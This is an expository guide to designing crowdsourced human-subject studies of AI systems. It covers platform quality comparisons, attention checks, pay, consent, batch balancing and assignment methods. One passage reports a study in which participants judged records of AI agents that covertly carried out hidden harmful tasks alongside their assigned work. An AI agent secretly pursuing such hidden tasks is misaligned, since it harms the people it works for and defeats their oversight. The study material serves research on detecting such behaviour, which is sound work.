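# Running human-subject studies of AI systems on crowdsourcing platforms: attention checks, pilots and balanced question batches

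## What these studies measure and how one is put together

In a human-subject study of an AI system, researchers record how people use the system or judge its output. Many of these studies run on crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific, CloudResearch Connect and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where members of the public sign up to do short tasks for pay. Researchers use these studies to find out whether people notice a chatbot's mistakes, how far they defer to it, and whether a warning or an explanation changes either.

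A randomized controlled trial measures how AI affects people by randomly giving some of them access to it and withholding it from others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which tries to set common standards for the field, contrasts these trials with benchmarks, the more familiar way to test an AI system. A benchmark scores the model's output on a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers put directly to the model.

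### Why testing the model alone is not enough

For medical advice, testing models alone and testing people who use them have produced very different results. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to identify what might be wrong in everyday medical scenarios. Tested alone, the three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group who could use any resource they liked and mostly used web search.

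The transcripts suggest that information was lost at two points. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66 to 73% of all conversations, so many participants had the right suggestion on their screen but left it out of their answer.

Cheaper tests, using exam questions or simulated patients, did not predict how real users performed. On some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on matching exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a second language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did much better than the real people, and their scores for naming conditions did not correlate with the real participants' scores across scenarios.

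Researchers also can't predict how well people will do with a model by subtracting a fixed amount for human error from the model's own score. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, into conversations between a person and a chatbot. GPT-4o alone answered 85% of the high-school mathematics questions correctly, while people using it answered 70 to 73% correctly. On questions about moral scenarios, the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 49% alone, people using it scored 72 to 74%, and people with no chatbot scored 79%. The models in both studies date from 2024, and their successors score far higher on their own, but finding out how much of the gap remains would require a new study with people.

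Some questions can't be answered by testing a model alone. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, set up assistants that were always right or always wrong over a series of conversations. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Most of the paper's experiments used students, not crowd workers, but the method is the same.

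What an AI assistant displays also affects how much people rely on it, even when the model stays the same. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave Prolific participants different versions of a fact-checking assistant. Showing its verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much, but showing only the search results and evidence did not.

### From advertisement to payment

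The researcher designs the study and pays for it. The platform maintains a pool of participants, advertises the study to them and handles payments. Survey software, such as Qualtrics or Gorilla, displays the questions and stores the responses, though some teams build their own web page instead. Participants, also called crowd workers, are people whom the researcher recruits and pays through the platform. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, approves the plan before recruitment starts.

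Chang and colleagues opened their study to Prolific members in the United States who spoke fluent English and had not taken part in an earlier trial run. On Prolific, researchers estimate a study's length, set the reward and choose eligibility criteria. Prolific then lists the study for everyone who meets those criteria. This study paid $5 for about 25 minutes, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

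A participant who accepts a study clicks a link to the survey software. The platform can insert the participant's ID into that link, as Northwestern University's *Prolific Study URL and URL parameters* explains, and the software stores it with the answers. The ID is often the only thing that connects the platform's payment record to the survey data.

Each participant in the ChatBench study read a consent form, which explained that they would answer some questions alone and some with an AI chatbot, and that they could withdraw. The software then randomly selected a subject, a set of 12 questions within that subject, and one of the two models. It also randomly assigned the participant either to attempt each chatbot question alone first or to go straight to the chatbot. The participant answered three questions unaided and nine with the chatbot, plus one easy question to check whether they were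 reading, and then filled in a feedback form.

At the end, the participant enters a completion code on the platform or follows an automatic redirect. According to Prolific's *How do I complete a submission successfully?*, the submission should then show as "Awaiting Review". The researcher approves it, which releases the payment, or sometimes rejects it.

Paying a participant and using their data are separate decisions. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because the chatbot had failed to respond to them, but still paid them.

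### A running example and its vocabulary

The running example is an invented study, similar in design to the preregistered oversight studies that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias*. A researcher wants to know whether people judge an AI assistant's answers more accurately when they also read an argument against each answer. The study has 120 questions with two possible answers each, such as whether Rome or New York is further north. The assistant answered 90 correctly and 30 incorrectly. Participants read a question and the assistant's answer, then judge whether the answer is correct. They see saved text, so a model update during the study cannot change what later participants read.

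A *condition* is one of the versions of a study to which participants are randomly assigned. This study has two conditions. One shows only the assistant's answer, and the other adds a counter-argument. Every question has a counter-argument, so on 90 of them it supports the wrong option. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) had six conditions, because participants watched an AI tool make one, three or five errors on either the easiest or the hardest tasks.

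*Random assignment* means placing each participant in a condition purely by chance. If participants could choose, the more careful ones might prefer to read the counter-arguments, and their care would look like an effect of the text. With random assignment, the two groups differ beforehand only by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce.

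Few people would answer 120 questions attentively in one sitting, so each participant sees 12. The researcher sorts the questions in advance into ten sets, called *question batches*, and gives each participant one whole batch. *Answers per question* is the number of usable participants who answered a given question. Each condition has 100 usable participants, who make 1,200 judgements in total, or ten answers per question. Real studies often collect fewer. Jain and colleagues averaged 5.5 ratings per item, and Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected three to five in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

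Three kinds of check test three different things:

- An *attention check* is an item with a known right response that shows whether the participant is reading. Jones and colleagues mixed in very easy questions that looked like the real ones, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry".
- A *comprehension check* tests whether the participant understood the instructions. In the running example it could ask whether the assistant is always right.
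- A *manipulation check* tests whether the participant noticed what was different about their condition, here whether they saw arguments against the assistant's answers.

The names are easy to confuse. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* lists "instructional manipulation checks" among the items it allows for measuring attention. These are attention checks as the terms are used above.

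The *pass rate* is the share of participants who pass a given check or set of checks. An *exclusion rule* is the stated criterion for leaving a participant's data out of the analysis. Northeastern University's *Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) advises researchers to specify in advance what counts as a low-quality response. A *usable participant* is one who finished the study and was not excluded.

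The remaining terms concern planning. A *pilot* is a small run before the main study that tests the procedure and estimates quantities needed to plan the study. *Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A *preregistration* is a dated public record, made before the researcher sees the data, of the hypotheses, exclusion rules, sample size and analysis.

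The outcome is the share of correct judgements, and it needs careful reading. A participant who agrees with the assistant every time, without reading a word, scores 75%. Identical totals can also hide quite different behaviour, as in these invented results:

| | Assistant's answer alone | With counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 810 of 900 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 90 of 300 (30%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
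| All correct judgements | 900 of 1,200 (75%) | 900 of 1,200 (75%) |

With the counter-argument, people catch twice as many mistakes, but for each extra mistake caught they also reject one more correct answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm, which an overall percentage can't show. Xu and colleagues reported their results separately for correct and incorrect AI suggestions. On questions where the model had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

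*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a sentence template for stating a finding, most of which a researcher can fill in before collecting any data. For the running example, it would read roughly: "Among adults on this platform judging two-choice questions in a single session, adding a counter-argument changed the share of correct judgements by X percentage points (confidence interval Y to Z), compared with the assistant's answer alone." The template ends with a statement that any wider claim needs further evidence. The design is not ready if the population, comparison and outcome are hard to fill in.

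### The order of decisions

The researcher works backwards from that sentence, which fixes the conditions and the outcome. The smallest difference worth detecting then determines, through a power calculation, how many usable participants the study needs. The remaining decisions can't be made strictly in order, because each depends on a number set by another.

The number of people to recruit depends on how many will be excluded. The running example needs 200 usable participants in total, so a researcher who expects to exclude one in ten needs about 222 people to complete the study. Published exclusion rates vary a lot. Xu and colleagues excluded 4 of 424 participants in their largest group. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) began with 293 submissions, lost 18 to failed comprehension checks and 35 to breaches of its integrity rules, and kept 240. The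 running example would need 202 people at the first rate and about 244 at the second. The rate depends on how hard the checks are, how the exclusion rule treats a failed check, and which participants the platform supplies, so the researcher has to choose the platform and write the checks before they can set a meaningful recruitment target.

Quotas depend on the number of batches. Ten batches in two conditions make 20 combinations, and each needs ten usable participants. If the researcher lengthens the session to 15 questions, only eight batches remain, and 100 usable participants per condition would mean a quota of 12.5 per batch. The researcher must then go up to 104 per condition or accept that some questions collect more answers than others. A longer session also costs more and may tire people, which could push the exclusion rate up again.

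A pilot can lead the researcher to revise almost any earlier step. In their pilot, Chang and colleagues found that college mathematics was too hard for most participants, who tended to accept the chatbot's first answer without much conversation. So they put only two college questions in each mathematics batch, alongside five elementary and five high-school questions.

Researchers preregister the study after the pilot, because the preregistration must include the exclusion rule, the sample size and the analysis, and the pilot may still change all three. They open the main study once it is preregistered.

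## Choosing a platform and recruiting participants

The platform determines who can see the study, which filters the researcher can set and how much each usable participant costs. On crowdsourcing platforms such as Mechanical Turk (MTurk), people choose studies from a list. Panel services such as Lucid and Qualtrics Panels invite members of market-research panels, and the service controls the pay. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, note that panels reach a larger and more varied group of people. But panels often limit studies to about 20 minutes, and one sample may come from several suppliers.

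CloudResearch has sold two easily confused products. Its MTurk Toolkit applies quality filters to MTurk's participant pool, while Connect, which is replacing the Toolkit, has a separate pool.

### Data quality by platform

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave the same short survey to 100 people on Connect, 100 on Prolific and 400 on MTurk, all in the United States, and paid each person $1.15. The survey contained 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Anyone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated. They were significantly negatively correlated for 21 pairs on Connect and 23 on Prolific. On MTurk, they were significantly *positively* correlated for 26 pairs.

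The correlations turn positive when many people tick much the same response all the way down the page, whereas random answers would only pull them towards zero. In the running example, the equivalent of ticking the same response throughout is accepting every answer the assistant gives. If 40% of participants in each condition did that, the share of wrong answers caught would fall from 30% to 18% in one condition and from 60% to 36% in the other, so the difference between conditions would shrink from 30 percentage points to 18.

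Screening did not fix the MTurk data. Kay excluded people who averaged under two seconds per item, gave the same response to more than half the survey in a row, or missed at least two of four items that told them what to select. This removed 47% of the sample, but 18 pairs were still significantly positively correlated. Kay also recruited 600 MTurk workers with more than 500 completed tasks and approval rates above 95%. Before screening, 26 pairs were again positively correlated. Screening removed 61% of these workers, but seven pairs were still positively correlated and only one became significantly negatively correlated. Kay suggests that researchers stop running studies on MTurk.

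Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), who had no ties to any platform, calculated what differences in data quality between recruitment sources cost in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*. They surveyed roughly 500 people from each of five sources. To count as high-quality, a respondent had to pass at least four of five attention checks, take at least three minutes, and have a unique ID, IP address and location. Respondents also had to avoid writing nonsense in the comment box and say that their data were good enough to use.

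| Source | High-quality respondents | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 67.9% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch's MTurk Toolkit | 62.0% | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics | 53.2% | $8.17 |
| University students | 52.8% | course credit only |
| MTurk | 26.4% | $4.36 |

At least 98% of Prolific participants passed each of the five attention checks, so Prolific's 67.9% is not an attention-check pass rate. Many of the losses came from people who called their own data poor (14%), shared a location with someone else (10%) or finished too quickly (10%). The students cost nothing, but recruiting them took 14 weeks.

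*Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) also ranked Prolific first, though three of its five authors worked at Prolific. Without filters, 69% of Prolific participants passed both attention checks, compared with 46% on MTurk and about 22% on each of two panels. Prolific also collected responses fastest, at 210 an hour, compared with 143 on MTurk and 16 to 23 on the panels. CloudResearch had objected to an earlier version of the work because many of its filters were off, so the researchers added a second study that used them. In that study, CloudResearch's Toolkit scored 5.78 out of 7 for overall quality, close to Prolific's 5.87, while MTurk scored 4.55.

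### Quality against representativeness

Platforms with more representative samples tend to have less careful participants. David Rand's research group measured both qualities in *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026), with 13,053 participants. Samples with demographic quotas, which fix how many people of each age or sex can take part, were closer to the US population in demographics and in other ways. But their participants were often less attentive, less honest or more hurried. Two attention checks early in the survey improved response quality without making the samples less representative.

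*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* ranked Connect and Prolific in the top group for response quality, the Toolkit in the middle, and Lucid and unfiltered MTurk at the bottom. About 70% of Lucid's participants answered on phones, which may explain some of its low score. The survey also included a well-known experiment on whether people favour more spending when a question mentions "the poor" instead of "welfare". The average effect appeared in all nine samples. Differences in the effect by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative samples, and weighting the others to match the population did not reproduce them.

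For the running example, Prolific or Connect should be good enough to compare the averages of the two conditions. Claiming that counter-arguments help older people more than younger ones would require a more representative sample. Even with quotas, volunteers are not a random sample of the public. Langer (2026), in slides for the American Association for Public Opinion Research's conference, quotes the association's advice to avoid claims of "representativeness" for volunteer online panels.

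These rankings also go out of date. Rand's group collected its data in 2022 and 2023, and Kay's data are from 2024. Cohen and colleagues describe how Prolific's pool changed in July 2021, after a blogger recommended the site to an audience of mostly young women as a way to make money. Participants' use of chatbots has since become a problem too, and these comparisons were not designed to measure it.

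### How much is the researcher's fault?

Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers, Not Recruitment Platforms*, argue that researchers blame MTurk for problems caused by their own study designs. They were replying to Webb and Tangney (2022), who reported that only 14 of their 529 MTurk participants (2.6%) gave valid data.

Cuskley and Sulik point out that most of the 529 never took part. Webb and Tangney had turned away 193 people as ineligible and 136 for failing a quiz on the consent form. Only 16 people, about 10% of those remaining, failed the attention checks, a rate no worse than in laboratory studies. Webb and Tangney paid roughly $6 for a task that took up to 50 minutes, did not filter participants by location, and asked for ten-sentence answers to two open questions. Cuskley and Sulik recommend that an online survey take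 5 to 15 minutes, and 20 at most. They compare recruiting directly from MTurk to hiring the first people who answer a classified advertisement.

This convincingly explains the 2.6%, but it doesn't explain Kay's later results. Kay's survey took about nine minutes, and people on every platform got the same questions and the same pay, so the design can't explain the gap between platforms. Cuskley and Sulik are right that the researcher is responsible for data quality, but that responsibility includes choosing the platform. They don't recommend using MTurk without vetting participants either. In their experience, adding CloudResearch's filters and re-recruiting only people who passed attention checks in an earlier study cut unusable responses about tenfold.

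### Eligibility filters

The *approval rate*, the share of a person's past submissions that researchers accepted, is the most familiar filter but a weak one. Academic researchers usually pay everyone who finishes, as Cohen and colleagues note, so careless people can keep high rates. In Peer and colleagues' first study, the median participant reported a 98% approval rate on both MTurk and Prolific. Their second study required at least 95% on every platform, and MTurk still did badly. CloudResearch's Toolkit drew on the same workers and did well, which suggests that CloudResearch's block on low-quality accounts made the difference.

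Requiring many past studies also has a drawback, because it selects people who have seen many experiments. In Douglas and colleagues' survey, the median Toolkit participant had taken 40 surveys in the past week. Frequent survey-takers gave better responses in the nine-sample comparison, so experience is not always bad for data. But a study of how newcomers react to a chatbot's mistakes should not require many past studies.

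Strict filters can work on a small scale. In *Can we trust online crowdworkers?*, Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020) required MTurk workers to have completed 10,000 tasks with 98% approval. These workers rated the gestures of animated characters much as participants on Prolific and in a laboratory did. However, each group had only 24 people, so the comparison could have missed small or moderate differences.

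Language and country filters matter in the running example because participants have to follow written arguments. Restricting the study to fluent English speakers in one country makes misunderstandings less likely, but the finding then applies only to people like them. It also makes sense to require a computer, because the study puts a question, an answer and an argument on one screen. Peer and colleagues found that people on computers gave better data than people on phones, by about 0.43 standard deviations. However, requiring a computer excludes anyone who only has a phone.

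Researchers should not advertise their eligibility criteria. Peer and colleagues told participants about a better-paid future study for people several years older than the age they had given, and 48% on Prolific and 60% on MTurk claimed to qualify. It is safer to filter on answers that members gave when they joined the platform, then ask the same questions again at the start of the study. Jonell and colleagues did this on Prolific without telling participants which answers had let them in, and turned away anyone whose answers no longer matched.

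### General pools, tested pools and freelancers

When a study needs people with a particular skill, researchers can recruit Prolific's "AI taskers", whom Prolific has already tested for work such as rating model output, or hire freelancers after reviewing their past work. Both options suit long or difficult tasks, but they cost more and supply fewer people. The results also may not hold for ordinary users, because the participants were selected for their skill.

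Jain and colleagues recruited Prolific members for their experiments, filtering them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They scored these participants against correct answers set by majority vote among three raters with special training in fact-checking. The running example is about how people in general judge an assistant, so its participants should come from the general pool.

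A researcher can also run a short paid screening study and invite only those who pass to the main study. This takes longer, and the people who return may be unusually motivated.

### Pay and bonuses

According to Kay, the minimum pay is $8 an hour on Prolific, $6.50 an hour on Connect and one cent per task on MTurk. Cuskley and Sulik pay at least the equivalent of $12 an hour, based on the average completion time in a pilot on the same platform. They measure that time from when participants give consent, because many people open a study and leave it for a while before starting.

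If the running example takes 15 minutes by that measure, each participant earns $3 at $12 an hour. If 222 people complete it and Prolific charges the 30% fee that Douglas and colleagues paid, the total is about $866, or $4.33 for each of the 200 usable participants. MTurk's fee in their study was 20%, but with Kay's 47% exclusion rate, the researcher would need to pay about 380 people, for a total of $1,368, or $6.84 per usable participant. MTurk is cheaper only if the researcher pays people less, which gives them a reason to hurry.

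Bonuses for accuracy are common, but they may have little effect. Jain and colleagues offered some participants double pay if at least 80% of their judgements were correct. Without AI help, accuracy was 67.3% among participants on ordinary pay and 68.9% among those offered the bonus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus also did not stop people from relying too much on the assistant when it showed its reasoning and verdict.

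A bonus can also change the result of the study. With ordinary pay, showing people search results and evidence raised accuracy by six percentage points over no help. Among people who could earn the bonus, the gain was 3.5 points and no longer statistically significant. Any bonus has to be the same in every condition and should depend on answers the researcher can score. Peer and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each puzzle they said they had solved, and 45% of MTurk workers claimed to have solved one that had no solution.

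### Keeping people out of two conditions

If the running example is run as a single study on Prolific, the survey software assigns each person to a condition and the platform can stop them from taking part twice. Preventing repeat participation is harder when each condition has its own listing or the project runs in several rounds.

Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, one with no help and nine with different versions of a fact-checking assistant, and ran each as a separate experiment. They divided one pool of Prolific members into ten non-overlapping groups and opened each experiment to a different group, so nobody could take part in two conditions.

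Some of the pool had practised in an earlier round, in which 475 people checked sentences without AI help. The researchers spread these people evenly across the new experiments so that practice would improve accuracy about equally in each condition. They also reran the no-help condition instead of reusing the earlier results, because accuracy can change with practice and the time of day or week.

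Each experiment allowed at most 175 people to work at once. A cap like this can stop a study from filling up with whoever is online when it opens, and it protects a live chatbot from too much traffic. The cap can hardly have mattered here, because each slice had only about 80 active members. Because the slices were so small, the experiments collected an average of only 185 hours of work each over three days, when the researchers had asked for 256. The average experiment had 72 participants. The researchers analysed only the first 42 judgements from each person, so that fast workers would not dominate the results.

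Later rounds show why they did this. When they recruited from the same pool again, people working without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice, though weaker participants dropping out may also explain it. The evidence display that had helped earlier no longer made a significant difference.

The slices do not protect one of Jain and colleagues' headline comparisons. They tested a system in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. It reached 91.3% accuracy when people saw the AI's evidence and 89.3% when they worked alone. But the people working alone came from the first round, while those who saw the evidence came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have raised accuracy in the later round, so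 it may account for some of the two-point advantage.

The same mistake could produce a false result in the running example. Suppose the researcher runs the condition without counter-arguments first, and 40 of the 100 people in the counter-argument condition have already taken part in that one. If practice improves their accuracy by 7.6 points, as in the rise from 75.1% to 82.7%, the counter-argument condition will score about three points higher even if the counter-arguments have no effect. Those 40 people may also remember the questions.

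The remedy for repeat participation is to keep a list of participant IDs from every pilot and earlier round, and to exclude those people from later listings or divide them evenly among the conditions. This only works within one pool. Peer and colleagues listed their first study on MTurk both directly and through CloudResearch, and had to remove 79 repeat submissions, nearly all from those two samples. They could find the repeats because both routes use the same IDs. Prolific uses different IDs, and 23% of the Prolific participants in their second study said they also used MTurk. A researcher who recruits from both MTurk and Prolific can't reliably tell who has taken part twice, which is a good reason to use only one.

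### Consent and what to say about the AI

Participants need to know how long the study takes, what it pays, that they can stop, what they will do with the AI and what the researcher will record. In Jain and colleagues' study, a tutorial covered the length, the pay and the reasons for checking AI output. Participants then had to answer every question in a short quiz correctly. Those with an assistant also read that it was still learning and could make mistakes, and that they should rely on it only as much as they thought it deserved.

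A warning like that may change how much people trust the assistant. If only one condition includes it, the researcher can't separate its effect from that of the design being tested. Both conditions in the running example should therefore include the same sentence, such as "Some of the assistant's answers are wrong." The warning shouldn't say that exactly a quarter are wrong, because participants might then reject three of the 12 answers to match.

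The consent form should also list any behaviour that the software records. Cuskley and Sulik suggest recording mouse movements, the time between clicks and whether someone has left the study's browser window, to distinguish slow readers from people who have stopped doing the study. Participants would not expect all of this from an ordinary survey. If they talk to a live chatbot, the form should also tell them that the researcher keeps the conversation, which company receives it and whether anyone will publish it. It should ask them not to enter names or private details.

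Many people will not read the consent form closely. Douglas and colleagues mentioned a colour in theirs and later asked participants what it was. On Prolific 99% remembered, compared with 76% on MTurk. Webb and Tangney's consent quiz was failed by 136 people, 40% of those who took it, but Cuskley and Sulik cite failure rates of about 25% to 45% in face-to-face studies, depending on the question. The researcher should therefore repeat the points about the AI and the recording on a short, separate page just before the task. At the end, the researcher should show participants the correct answers, since everyone in the running example will have read some false ones.

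## Dividing the questions into balanced batches

Real question sets can be much larger than the 120 in the running example. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked people to act as managers and assign each task to a human worker or an AI system. Participants saw how much more accurate one worker was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the work. Combining 15 differences in accuracy with 21 levels of enjoyment gave 315 tasks. Each participant did 63, which was expected to take 15 to 20 minutes, so doing all 315 would have taken at least 75 minutes.

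Splitting the questions also brings in more people, which matters because people differ in how harsh or careful they are. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, point out that a study with three ratings of each of 100 texts could have used three people or 300. They simulated studies in which all the summarization systems were equally good, then applied standard tests that ignore who gave which rating. When three people rated everything, the tests found a false difference about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 60 people, the rate was only about three percentage points above the intended 5%. In the running example, 20 people answering all 120 questions would give as many judgements as 200 people answering 12 each, but the result would depend far more on who those 20 people were.

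Every question should get about the same number of answers, and every batch should contain about the same mix of questions. Neither kind of balance helps much without the other, as when questions get equal numbers of answers but one batch contains most of the assistant's mistakes, or when the mix is perfect but 16 people get one batch and five get another.

### Choosing the questions for each batch

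Suppose the 120 questions in the running example cover geography, history and science, with 40 questions in each subject. The assistant got ten wrong in each. Half of the 120 are hard, judging by how many people got them right in a pilot. Dividing everything by ten gives the recipe for a batch:

| | All 120 questions | Each batch of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in each subject | 40 | 4 |
| Wrong AI answers in each subject | 10 | 1 |
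| Easy questions, AI right | 50 | 5 |
| Easy questions, AI wrong | 10 | 1 |
| Hard questions, AI right | 40 | 4 |
| Hard questions, AI wrong | 20 | 2 |

Each batch therefore has nine right AI answers and three wrong ones, the same three-in-four share that Recchia and colleagues used. The researcher can build the batches like this:

1. Sort the questions into six piles: for each subject, one pile where the assistant was right and one where it was wrong.
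2. Shuffle each pile and deal it out to the ten batches, one question at a time, like cards. Each batch gets three questions from every pile of 30 and one from every pile of ten.
3. Count the easy and hard questions in each batch, separately for right and wrong AI answers. If a batch has too many hard ones, swap one for an easy question from the same pile in another batch. This leaves the subjects and the number of wrong answers unchanged.
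4. Read each batch from beginning to end, and swap out any question that gives away the answer to another.

In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) had many more overlapping questions. They asked people how likely one event was to follow another, such as how likely someone who thanks their boss is to mean it, or to be in tears. Each opening event had a typical and an unusual follow-up, and no opening event appeared twice in a batch. Anyone who saw both follow-ups could have rated one by comparing it with the other.

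Dealing from piles works better than giving each participant 12 questions at random, because with random draws only 27% of participants in the running example would see exactly three wrong answers. About five of the 200 would see none, so their data couldn't show whether they catch mistakes, and about nine would see six or more. This variation would also distort individual scores. Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and catches 30% of wrong ones, the average rates without counter-arguments, would be expected to score 90% on a batch with no wrong answers and 60% on a batch with six.

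The mix also affects how to interpret a score. In one part of their study, Xu and colleagues showed participants records of AI agents at work and asked whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. In some records the agent completed only its assigned task, and in others it also carried out a hidden harmful one. Each of the 26 assignments had up to four harmful records and two harmless ones, so the subject of a record gave little clue to the right answer. The final set had 71 harmful records and 35 harmless ones, so someone who called every record suspicious would have been right 67% of the time. Participants did far worse, answering correctly only 43.8% of the time on the records used for testing. A reader who didn't know the mix might think that score was close to guessing.

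The position of the correct option needs balancing too. Xu and colleagues also used 146 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and kept the order of its data file, which always lists the correct answer first. They think this is unlikely to have affected the results much, but it is hard to be sure. Individual participants were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. If one answer in ten came from someone ticking the first option without reading, the rest would have been right only about 31% of the time.

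In the running example, the researcher wants both the correct option and the assistant's choice to come first in six of the 12 questions. No fixed order achieves both, because the assistant gets nine questions right and three wrong. The easiest solution is to reverse the options for half of the participants who get each batch, and to record which order each person saw. The questions can appear in a random order for each participant, as in Xu and colleagues' study.

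### How uneven the counts become by chance

Suppose each of the 200 participants independently draws 12 of the 120 questions at random. Each participant then has a one-in-ten chance of drawing any given question, so the number of answers per question follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 200 × 0.1 = 20 and a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2. Most questions would get between 12 and 28 answers.

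Fixed batches don't reduce this spread if the software picks a batch at random for each person (simple randomization). Each participant still has a one-in-ten chance of getting a given batch, so the mean and standard deviation are the same. But the response counts for all 12 questions in a batch now rise or fall together.

| How 200 participants get their questions | Standard deviation of answers per question (mean 20) | Do the 12 questions in a batch share one count? |
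|---|---|---|
| Each person draws 12 of 120 | 4.2 | There are no batches |
| Fixed batches, simple randomization | 4.2 | Yes |
| Fixed batches, equal quota for each | 0 | Yes, always 20 |

In the running example as a whole, the uneven counts reduce precision only slightly, so a researcher who finds them after the study has ended can still use the data. If a question has n answers, the variance of its average score is proportional to 1/n. When n varies around a mean of 20, the average of 1/n exceeds 1/20 by a proportion roughly equal to the variance of n divided by the square of its mean. That is 18/400, or about 4.5%, which is similar to losing nine of the 200 participants. Within one condition, where the mean is ten answers, the increase is about a tenth.

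The problem is worse in small studies. With 50 participants, each question gets five answers on average, and about 11% of questions would get two or fewer. With independent draws, that means around 13 questions scattered across the set. With fixed batches and simple randomization, each whole batch has the same 11% chance of going to two people or fewer, and there is roughly a 70% chance that this happens to at least one batch. If that batch contains the only questions of some type, the study will have almost no data on that type.

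Uneven numbers of answers per question matter more when the researcher reports results for single questions. Collins and colleagues plotted the share of people who chose the human worker for each of their 315 tasks, so they needed a reasonable number of answers to every task and collected 40 for each.

### Assigning participants to batches and conditions

Each of the 20 combinations of batch and condition is a *cell*, and the researcher should assign the same number of people to each cell. Balancing batches and conditions separately would put 20 people in each batch and 100 in each condition, but the people in a batch might still split 14 to 6 between the conditions.

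A split like that can create a false difference. Suppose people score 55% on one hard batch and 75% on each of the other nine, whatever condition they are in. If 14 of the 100 people in one condition get the hard batch and 6 of the 100 in the other do, the conditions average 72.2% and 73.8%. The 1.6-point gap comes entirely from the assignment. Giving each batch to the same number of people in both conditions would have prevented it, as would making the batches equally difficult. It makes sense to aim for both because pilot estimates of difficulty are rough.

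*Permuted blocks* keep the cells equal:

1. List the 20 cells, such as "batch 4 with counter-arguments".
2. Shuffle the list.
3. Give the next 20 people to arrive one cell each, in the shuffled order.
4. Shuffle the list again for the following 20 people, and continue until ten blocks are full.

After 200 people, every cell has exactly ten, and the cell counts never differ by more than one along the way. In clinical trials, doctors who can predict the last places in a block might steer particular patients into them. This is not much of a risk on a crowdsourcing platform, where software makes the assignments and participants can't see the list.

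*Least-filled assignment* uses a running count of the people in each cell instead of a list. The software assigns each new arrival to the cell with the fewest people, choosing at random if several are tied. If everyone finishes, the result is much the same as with permuted blocks. Least-filled assignment works better when people drop out, because the count can go back down and the next arrival fills the gap. The count should include people who are still working as well as usable participants. Otherwise, everyone who arrives in the first ten minutes could end up in the same few cells.

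The same method can work without batches. For each new participant, the software picks the questions with the fewest responses so far in that person's condition, while keeping the mix at nine right AI answers and three wrong ones. This needs a custom web page connected to a database and is harder to check than a list of ten batches.

Giving each person one whole batch also keeps the workload equal. Mechanical Turk by default lets people do as many items as they like, so a few fast workers can supply much of the data. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide machine translations among the professional translators who rate them. They simulated repeated studies from a set of nearly 140,000 ratings and measured how often a repeat gave the same ranking of translation systems. They recommend giving every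 rater an equal share of the work, and strongly recommend having one rater judge every system's translation of the same text, so that a harsh rater is equally harsh on all the systems.

That second recommendation doesn't work in the running example, because anyone who judged a question without its counter-argument would remember the question when they saw it again with one. The nearest substitute is to use the same ten batches in both conditions, which keeps the questions identical, although the participants still differ.

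### Replacing people who drop out or fail

Permuted blocks assign ten people to each cell, but the study needs ten whose data are usable. Collins and colleagues ran two studies under a preregistered rule that recruitment would continue until 40 people in every batch had passed the quality checks. The second study used three versions of each of the 315 tasks, labelled low, medium or high stakes, for a total of 945, and gave every participant 21 tasks at each level.

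| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 315 | 945 |
| Batches of 63 | 5 | 15 |
| People recruited | 344 | 905 |
| Failed quality checks | 107 | 275 |
| Tried to take part more than once | 17 | 22 |
| Surplus to the quota | 20 | 8 |
| Kept | 200 | 600 |

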